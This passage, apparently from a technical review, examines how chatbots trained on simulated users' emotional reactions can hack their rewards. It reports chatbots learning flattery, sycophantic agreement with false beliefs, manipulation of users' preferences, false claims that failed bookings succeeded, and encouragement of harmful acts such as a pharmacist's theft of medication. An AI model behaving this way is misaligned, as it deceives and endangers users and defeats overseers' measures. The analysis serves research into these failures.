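1. DeepSeek-V3 receives a character to play, with a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. The character may want practical advice, for example, or may want to hear that they were not at fault.
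2. The character describes the problem, and the chatbot replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 writes an analysis of the reply. It covers what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention, and what the character would think and feel. It ends with a number from −10 to +10.
4. The program adds this number to the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3 then writes the character's next message in a matching mood.
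5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls so low that the character walks out, or when the turns run out.

The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 70 gets a reward of 0.7. Because only the final score counts, the chatbot isn't penalized for upsetting the character early on if the score recovers by the end. The character also doesn't exist after the conversation, so the reward can't reflect whether any advice worked.

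The researchers call this reward "verifiable", a term borrowed from mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Here, people can read the reasons DeepSeek-V3 gave for each change in the score, but nobody can check how an invented person feels.

The researchers used two standard algorithms to train the chatbot on these rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of replies that earned more reward than expected, while limiting how far the model can change in one step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several attempts at the same conversation, four here, and raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. The researchers also trained versions of the chatbot that had to write out their reasoning before each reply.

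### What the training changed

The best version was trained with PPO and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers tested it on 100 new conversations about personal problems, on everyday chat, and on standard tests of other skills.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached 100 | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
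| Average score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 76.6% |
| Coding problems solved | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| Score for following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The chatbot became far better at pleasing the simulated user and lost little of its ability at other tasks. Without the written thoughts, PPO scored only 61.7. GRPO was steadier, scoring 72.0 with the thoughts and 68.3 without them.

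The chatbot's style also changed during training. At first it gave structured, solution-focused replies, which tended to lower the emotion score. Later it praised the user more often, and its use of what the researchers call "deep empathy" grew more than eightfold. Advice stayed rare, but its effect changed. On average, a reply containing advice lowered the score by about 4 points at the start of training and raised it by the end.

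The researchers also tried a more demanding simulated user. The standard one often responds well to general encouragement, even if the chatbot has missed what the user wants. The demanding one reveals less about itself and responds well only when the chatbot addresses its goal. Its score rose after 33% of the sample replies, compared with 52% for the standard user.

Training with the demanding user gave worse results. The best version scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the version without written thoughts scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Even when the demanding user did the testing, chatbots trained with the standard user did better (among those that wrote out their thoughts, 59.6 against 44.7). The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely pleases a demanding user, so it gets too little reward early on to learn from. This is plausible, and it makes the choice of user difficult for builders,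 because the user that is easiest to learn from also rewards vague encouragement.

### Whether the chatbot exploited the reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Tencent's researchers argue that their chatbot didn't do this. They point out that the emotion score comes with written reasons, unlike the output of most reward models, and that the simulated users want different things, so no single trick should please them all.

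The researchers also checked whether the chatbot raised its score just by writing more. With PPO, the version that wrote out its thoughts at first produced shorter output than the version that didn't, and its output grew longer only after its scores were already higher. With GRPO, it wrote less than the other version for most of the training. They conclude that the chatbot developed "a genuinely empathetic style".

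The check on length was useful, but it doesn't rule out flattery, which can be as short as "You did nothing wrong." Praise was one of the strategies that grew, and "deep empathy" includes working out what the user really needs, agreeing with the user's view, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent. The results combine all of these, so they don't show how much of the growth came from insight and how much from agreement or invention. For users whose hidden intention is to hear that they weren't at fault, the reward favors agreement.

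The test is also subject to the same errors as the training. Unless the researchers state otherwise, DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both, and the test conversations use the same eight hidden intentions. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates warm phrases, training will teach the chatbot to use them and the test will then count them as progress. The researchers do report that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with separate ratings of empathy. These correlations are a good reason to use the score to compare ordinary chatbots, but a weaker reason to trust it for a chatbot that has been trained to raise it.

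Outside tests found smaller gains. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's released chatbot scored 61.8 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence test graded by a different language model, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model. The untrained model's best score in eight runs was 61.6, almost as high as the trained model's. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Tencent's method with an untrained model in four kinds of conversation, including emotional support and academic peer review. Tencent's method did better on 15 of 16 measures, mostly by small margins.

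Both teams were promoting rival methods, and EQ-Bench3 covers different situations from those in Tencent's training. Still, the chatbot's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on one test but only from 60.1 to 61.8 on another, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to its simulated user.

### Rewarding improvement over other replies

A final emotion score depends partly on things the chatbot can't control, such as how upset the user already was. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing replies with one another. Its system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a restaurant.

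At each point in a conversation, LUSTER generates several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each one. A positive reaction counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply, which the researchers call its *emotion advantage*, is:

(score of this reply − average score of all the replies) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a user is angry, and three of four possible replies leave them angry while the fourth calms them to neutral. The scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the calming reply about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Without this adjustment, the calming reply would get 0, less than any reply that pleased a user who was already cheerful. If all the replies get the same reaction, the program discards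 them because their scores can't be used to rank them.

The comparison removes the effect of the user's starting mood, but the reward still goes to whichever reply produces the best immediate reaction. LUSTER's builders could see the consequences because, unlike Tencent's researchers, they had a separate measure of whether the system had done its job. These are the results with simulated users for a version built on a Llama model:

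| Training | Tasks completed | Average user emotion (−1 to 1) | Details missing or made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Examples with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on the emotion reward alone produced the happiest users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system learned to please the simulated user even when its information was incomplete or false. For example, a user who is wrongly told that a table is booked will be happy until they find out at the restaurant that it isn't. Adding the task reward recovered the lost task completions but removed about two-thirds of the gain in emotion.

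The pattern didn't hold for a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, where the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. The researchers think that different models exploit the same reward in different ways, so a builder can't assume that a reward that was harmless with one model will be harmless with another.

Paid participants also used LUSTER, a test that few of these projects ran. People who used the version with both rewards reported success 91% of the time and rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 88% and 4.05 for the version trained only on human examples. Each version received just under 100 ratings, and the paper reports statistical significance only for comparisons with an older system. Because the two versions differed in both rewards, the comparison can't show how much the emotion reward contributed.

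The version with both rewards asked clarifying questions in 73% of conversations, up from 53%, which probably helped people get what they wanted. It also ended conversations warmly about twice as often. People may find that pleasant, but it resembles the farewells that got Meta's chatbot heart reactions.

### Scoring a reply from several perspectives

PERM, the method developed by Wang and colleagues, uses four scores instead of one. It draws on a 1981 theory by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, which treats empathy as an exchange. One person understands another and expresses that understanding, and the other person then feels understood. The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, rates them from four angles:

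- **Resonation:** whether the analysis correctly identifies what the user feels and why.
- **Expression:** whether the reply conveys that understanding naturally and warmly.
- **Reception:** whether the user would feel better after reading the reply.
- **Bystander:** whether an onlooker would find the reply clear, accurate and free of flattery.

The program scales every rating to lie between 0 and 1. It combines the first three with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, and then subtracts a penalty if the bystander score is below 1:

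Reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) − 0.5 × (1 − bystander)

A warm reply that misunderstands the user gets a low reward. Suppose a reply scores 0.8 for expression and 0.8 for reception, but only 0.2 for resonation because the analysis behind it is wrong. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.4, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. If the bystander score is 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.2.

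With little or no bystander penalty, the chatbot became what the researchers call "ingratiating or fawning" and stopped solving the user's problem. Removing the penalty raised its EQ-Bench3 warmth rating from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its overall score from 66.6 to 64.9. When the penalty was too strong, the chatbot became cautious and learned empathy more slowly.

PERM's training also penalized very long replies, but its chatbot still became fawning when the bystander penalty was weak. This weakens the argument that Tencent's researchers based on reply length, because it shows that controlling length doesn't prevent flattery. It doesn't prove that Tencent's chatbot also became fawning, since the two methods use different rewards.

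Training with all four PERM scores raised the EQ-Bench3 score of the same Qwen model that Tencent used from 60.1 to 66.6. In addition, 68 people compared replies without knowing which model had written them. On EQ-Bench3 situations, they preferred PERM's replies for empathy 69% of the time over the untrained model's and 67% of the time over those of a model trained with a general-purpose reward model. On simpler everyday situations, PERM tied with the model trained on the general-purpose reward. These people were reading about someone else's problem, so they were closer to the bystander than to the person seeking comfort. PERM also trained on single replies, so it may miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

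EmoLLM adds other safeguards. During training, the chatbot predicts how its reply will change the user's needs and feelings, and a judge model rates whether the prediction is plausible. The judge also scores the reply's factual reliability. Like the task reward in LUSTER, this score doesn't depend on how the user reacts, although another language model has to decide what counts as reliable.

### A single score or a yes-or-no judgement

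The form of the reward also affects how easily a chatbot can exploit it. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model while building an AI companion. Both learned from the same pairs of better and worse replies. The first, based on a model called WorldPM, scored each reply with a single number. The second wrote out its reasoning about what the particular user needed, compared the reply with a reference answer, and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the reply better and 0 if it did not.

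On test data, the single-number model picked the better reply 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the largest reasoning judge, though the judge faced a stricter test because it had to be right with the replies shown in both orders. During reinforcement learning, however, the single-number model gave higher scores to longer replies whatever they contained, and within a few training steps the chatbot's replies had grown to the maximum length. The better replies in the training data had usually been longer, so the model had learned to treat length as quality. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and the researchers did not see this problem.

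They then gave the single-number model some of the judge's features. When it had to compare each reply with a reference answer, the exploitation began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Turning the model's output into a yes or no also delayed the exploitation, probably because making a reply longer or more gushing can keep raising a continuous score but can't raise a yes-or-no reward once the reply beats the reference answer. Since these changes only delayed the failure, the judge's reasoning, or something else about the judge, probably mattered too.

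A reasoning judge can still be fooled. The Echo-N1 researchers also trained two judges to reward the chatbot for sounding human. One saw only the reply, and the other saw the whole conversation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the judge that saw only the reply was right about 91% of the time, compared with 31% for the other. Yet when the researchers used it as a reward, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that made no sense in the conversation. Only the judge that saw the whole conversation was usable. In both comparisons, the model with the better test results made the worse reward, which is a strong reason to try out a reward model in training before relying on its test accuracy.

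Zhang and colleagues criticise the simulated user in RLVER because the same model plays the character and scores the conversation. Their own test uses one program to play the user, without information about how the conversation will be scored, another to direct the story, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do the scoring. The trained chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult conversations, and the model it was built from succeeded in none. Separating the roles is a better design, but the scoring isn't fully independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the reference answers that the chatbot was trained to beat. The chatbot may have partly learned to produce responses that Gemini rates highly, and the test included no real users to show whether people prefer them too.

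## Why stronger optimisation separates the reward from its purpose

A reward can be a fair guide to good replies and still produce bad ones when training optimises it strongly. For example, training with the Echo-N1 reward model that did best on test data led the chatbot to write at maximum length. Theorists have described at least five ways this can happen. Training can select for errors in the estimate, change the signal without changing the feeling, change the feeling by means the person would reject, change the person, or average over people the system can't tell apart. Each produces different evidence, and a fix for one may not help with another.

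### Three replies to a quarrel

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister that was partly her own fault. The chatbot can write three kinds of reply. V is how much she would endorse a reply on reflection, and R is the reward, such as a prediction of how pleased she will look.

| Reply | Endorsed value (V) | Reward (R) | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0 | 50% |
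| Kind and candid | 1 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Flattering | −0.5 | 1 | 5% |

The reward correctly puts the curt reply below the candid one, but it puts flattery slightly above candour.

Chatbot training usually includes a *KL penalty*, a cost that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one, and average this over the replies the new model writes. Training then looks for the policy that maximises:

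mean reward − b × KL

A small b weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, so training pushes harder towards high rewards. The best policy's shares are the starting shares times exp(R/b), rescaled to add up to 100%. With b = 0.25, the multipliers are 1 for curt replies, 24.5 for candid ones and 54.6 for flattering ones. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives 0.5, 11.0 and 2.7, so candid replies make up 77% of the total.

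| Training | Curt | Candid | Flattering | Mean reward | Mean endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| b = 0.25 | 4% | 77% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| b = 0.1 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| b = 0.05 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.97 | −0.29 |

As training gets stronger, the mean reward keeps rising, but the mean endorsed value peaks at 0.69, near b = 0.32, and then falls until the average reply is worse than a curt one.

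The early gain comes from the *covariance* of V and R, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that weak training changes the average of any feature of the replies by about 1/b times that feature's covariance with the reward. Before training, the covariance of V and R is 0.16, because the biggest difference in reward is between curt replies and the rest, and most of the rest are candid. For b = 1, the formula predicts that the mean endorsed value will rise by 0.16, and the exact calculation gives 0.15.

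The reward ranks curt replies correctly against the others, but as training removes them, the chatbot is left choosing between candour and flattery, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. A strong push is equivalent to a series of weak ones, so the formula applies again at each stage with the current shares. By b = 0.25 the covariance is −0.03, and any further push lowers the endorsed value.

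Starting with fewer flattering replies only delays this, unless there are none at all. If one reply in 10,000 had been flattering at the start instead of one in 20, flattery would still become as common as candour at a b of about 0.02.

The example shows that a reward that rises with endorsement at first can later lead away from it, but not that real rewards have this shape. If flattery had earned 0.7 instead of 1, harder training would have pushed the endorsed value towards 1. The example also assumes that training finds the best policy and that the woman's tastes stay the same. But *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in practice, where training on a learned reward typically helps at first and later produces padded or overcautious answers.

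### Selecting for error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

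Random error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose a chatbot drafts many replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect on the user's mood. The winner probably has a good effect, but random error probably also raised its prediction. If true effects and errors are independent and vary equally, on average half of the winner's predicted lead over the average reply is error. A builder would notice this when a second, independent estimate of the winning reply's effect came out lower than the first. The result is disappointing but not harmful, since the winner is still better than average.

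Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as optimisation that moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. A mood classifier may work well on ordinary conversations because kind words usually come with attention to the problem. Its scores may be uninformative for a reply that consists entirely of endearments, and strong optimisation will eventually produce such replies if they score well.

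In the adversarial variant, someone else exploits the measure. Players who learn that a game gets easier when they scowl could scowl on purpose.

The damage done by errors in the measure depends on how often they are extreme and whether they are linked to the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a very weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

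Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. They call the effect *benign* if the measure loses its correlation with the goal among top scorers but the goal still rises without limit, *weak* if the goal stalls short of its best, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves around zero, selecting only cases that score above a high threshold m gives:

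Expected goal ≈ m × (variance of goal + covariance) / (variance of goal + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

The covariance is between the goal and the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the formula can give a negative value. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point the measure rises. An emotion estimate could behave like this if it overrated the replies that served people worst.

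### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Builders use the KL penalty partly to keep a model close to replies for which the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do this when the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme scores are much more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose that, because of errors, one reply in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such replies one time in a thousand gains at least 10 points of reward on average. Its KL from the original model is about 0.02, because it behaves like that model the other 999 times. For comparison, moving the three replies from their starting shares to those at b = 0.25 has a KL of 0.58. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a 10-point gain would require a KL of at least 50. So with a heavy tail, a policy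 can get a very large reward with almost no KL penalty, even though its replies are no better than before. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty makes true value grow without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and if true value has no upper limit. They tested two public reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the overoptimisation other researchers have found comes from a link between error and true value.

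A light tail guarantees little, as the three replies show. Their rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so there is no tail at all, yet hard training still ends in flattery. RLVER's emotion score also has a ceiling, which rules out a heavy tail, but its errors can still depend on how flattering a reply is.

An estimate can even be right on average at every level of true value and still mislead. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, the estimate is exact for very good and very bad replies and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling replies, because only their scores can be raised by error.

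### Changing the signal without the feeling

Random error exists before a system acts, but in causal Goodhart the system's own actions break the link between the measure and its purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the measure without teaching students anything. Systems that read emotion are vulnerable to this because they can detect a feeling only through an expression, such as a smile, a heart or a thank-you. Anything that produces the expression directly will raise the system's estimate of the feeling, as the farewells from Meta's chatbot did.

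The proxy and the goal can also share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they contain more information. If a reward model learns to favour length, as Echo-N1's did, training can make answers longer without making them more informative. A correlation between length and quality in old data can't show whether this will happen, because nobody was lengthening those answers to raise a reward model's score.

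When the reward separates from its purpose, a gap appears between the signal and other evidence of the same feeling. If users send a quarter more hearts but their answers to a private question about their mood don't change, the system has probably learned to elicit hearts without improving mood. A second measure that depends on the same expression wouldn't show the gap.

### Raising the feeling by means the person would reject

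A better sensor can't help if the estimate is already right. The flattering reply may please the woman most, in which case R measures her pleasure accurately and the fault lies in what the builder chose to reward. She would report a better mood as the reward rose, so the problem would show only when she learned what the chatbot had left out and was asked whether she approved.

Shapira and colleagues trace one version of this, sycophancy, from people's judgements to a chatbot's behaviour. They define sycophancy narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on that model's scores. The relevant pairs contain one reply that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Each pair has a log-odds value, the logarithm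 of the chance that people prefer the agreeing reply divided by the chance that they prefer the correction. If the average of these values is above zero, and the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the reward will favour agreement on average.

The agreeing reply can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09 because the one near-certain loss outweighs the nine small advantages.

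The average reward predicts the effect of weak training, but the effect of strong training depends on the highest scores. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while one in ten agreeing replies earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Weak training (b = 1) reduces agreement, because it earns less on average. Strong training (b = 0.1) increases agreement, because the few agreeing replies that earn 1 outweigh all other replies. A reward could therefore look safe in a short trial but be unsafe for longer training. The effect is also smaller if the starting model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, because moderate training then has little agreement to amplify.

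To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it.

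People may prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken message because it seems supportive, or because they believe the same mistake. The second reason leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply. They don't test this, but every chatbot that learns from its own users' reactions is judged this way.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply:

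Penalty = b × log(average of exp(R/b) for agreeing replies / average of exp(R/b) for the others)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the three-reply example, if flattery counts as agreement, the penalty at b = 0.05 is 0.24. This lowers flattery's reward from 1 to 0.76, just below candour's. Flattery returns to its starting share of 5%, candour makes up the other 95%, and the mean endorsed value rises from −0.29 to 0.93.

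That result depends on a detector that recognises flattery without error. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. They prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but leave testing it to later work. The penalty is also designed only to keep sycophancy from growing, so a model that starts out sycophantic will stay that way.

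### Making people easier to please

A system that talks to people for months can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user named Alice who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating badly but satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

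This is also a problem when endorsement is the target, because a system can produce the endorsement used to judge it. Telling Alice everything about how the assistant works might not resolve this, since she may keep her new preferences after hearing the explanation.

Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the person's reward function change in response to the system's actions. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third step. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system with an infinite time horizon and a discount factor above 0.5 will convert him.

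Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. A system that considers only the next click gains nothing from spending a week changing someone's views, but it still gains from serving clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon always benefits from changing a person if the changed person would score it higher in the long run than the unchanged person ever could. The proof covers a simple case with two possible reward functions, where the person cannot return to the first after changing.

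They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing people so that they give higher scores later can pay |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
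| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change caused by the system | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Clickbait and other quick influence can still pay |
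| Privileged reward | The version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF closest to the second, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. The last row requires *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that every version of the person rates the system at least as highly as its absence. Bob before and after his conversion would never agree about the conspiracy theories, so a system that met this condition would not convert him.

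This kind of drift shows up as a rising reward for the same behaviour from the same person. Growing skill or trust could also cause that rise, so a builder would have to compare users with similar people who don't have the system, and ask users about the change both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues' examples show that these incentives can exist, but give no data on how often real systems act on them.

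### Averaging over people the system can't tell apart

Even if nobody's wishes change, different people want different things, and the reward often doesn't record who wants what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*, which includes who gave the feedback, what mood they were in and which instructions they were following.

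A standard reward model that learns from comparisons with hidden context provably ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating another reply, across everyone who might be judging. It reflects how many people prefer a reply but not how strongly they prefer it.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying, a loss of 1 point each. For the other 20%, the information is worth 20 points. Including it gains an average of 3.2 points per user, but replies that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower. The reward model's ranking matches average benefit if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds the same kind of random variation to the value of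 every reply. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a vote for one reply over another doesn't show how strongly the voter feels.

Because an emotion score records strength of feeling, averaging it can let a minority with strong preferences outweigh the majority. Suppose a quarter of users want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Their emotion scores are 1 for a reassuring reply and 0 for a candid one. The other users' scores are 0.6 for reassurance and 0.7 for candour. Reassurance averages 0.70 and candour 0.53, so a chatbot that can't tell the users apart gets the highest average score by reassuring everyone, including the three-quarters who prefer candour. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found this kind of spillover when they trained chatbots on simulated users.

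A good average can hide this problem, but disagreement about the same reply reveals it. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores when they trained a model on helpfulness ratings alone, and 77% when they used harmlessness ratings alone. When they mixed the two sets without labels, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that something outside the replies was influencing the judgements.

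### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making human happiness the goal of very intelligent machines. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire this learned ability into more intelligent machines as their emotional values, with human happiness as reward and unhappiness as punishment.

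Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the idea in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", because the recogniser might count them as smiles.

Hibbard answered in a 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be more accurate than a human and tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the objection contradicts itself because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a face.

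In reply, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine that makes high-scoring smiley faces is succeeding at its goal, because its goal is whatever the learned recogniser rewards. The machine may have an accurate model of what its builders intended and still make them. He also argued that correction would come too late. Early in its development, the machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody trains it to reject them. Once it can, the smiley faces would add far more to its score than its builders' frowns would subtract.

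Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge of contradiction, because a system can know what someone meant without being rewarded for doing it. But the reply doesn't show that Hibbard's recogniser would fail, which depends on whether it stays accurate in situations far from its training examples. This is the problem of extremal Goodhart. Hibbard could fairly say that a good enough recogniser would stay accurate, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that nobody had shown how to build one.

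Hibbard had also revised the plan in 2004 so that machines would keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people they currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. Unlike a fixed recogniser, the revision does offer a way to correct one that has gone out of date. However, it relies on the agreement of people whom the machine is already influencing, so it would have trouble with Alice.

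Even a perfect recogniser would not solve the whole problem. It could tell a real smile from a picture of one, but not whether the smile came from good advice or a comforting lie. Only an enormously powerful machine could fill the galaxy with smiley faces, but a chatbot can learn to flatter from a reward that ranks two good-looking answers in the wrong order.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

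In the simplest safe case, the reward ranks every reply the system could give in the same order as the user's informed judgement, even if its numbers are wrong. With such a reward, training harder would always improve the result in the three-reply example. The order has to hold for each user and each situation, even as the system changes those users and situations.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a less exact reward can also be safe if its errors have light tails and are independent of true value. These conditions are plausible for errors such as camera noise, but less so for the errors of a model that scores warmth as help, because those are largest on warm replies that don't help.

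Otherwise, a builder can use the proxy for as long as it still correlates with endorsement among the replies the system currently gives. A positive overall correlation before training isn't enough, since in the example it later changed sign. The builder has to keep collecting informed judgements, leave them out of the reward, and stop training when they no longer improve. Stopping near b = 0.32 would have kept nearly all of the available gain, but the builder couldn't find that point from the reward, which rises both before and after it.

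A reward is easier to check when the system has few options. If a game can only choose among three lengths of pause after a defeat, its designers can ask players about all three and see whether the reward ranks them correctly. A chatbot can write replies that nobody has ever judged, and strong optimisation will favour whichever the reward overrates most.

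## Experiments with language models trained to please users

The chatbot in the quarrel example was invented. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage theft and drug use, to lie about bookings, and to save their worst behaviour for the users who rewarded it.

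### Four settings with simulated ratings

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. The researchers placed it in four settings and had another language model write about 128,000 opening situations, so that no situation was repeated.

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
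| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of their sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, change the subject or put the user off the idea |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

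A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The program labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down. It trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the new version. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses examples that are each labeled good or bad. Companies get this kind of data from real users, who rarely compare two answers to the same question.

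Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and advised her to replace the stock exactly so nobody would notice.

The researchers found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The behaviour could also spread between settings. A chatbot trained only to give advice lied consistently about bookings.

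### Singling out two users in a hundred

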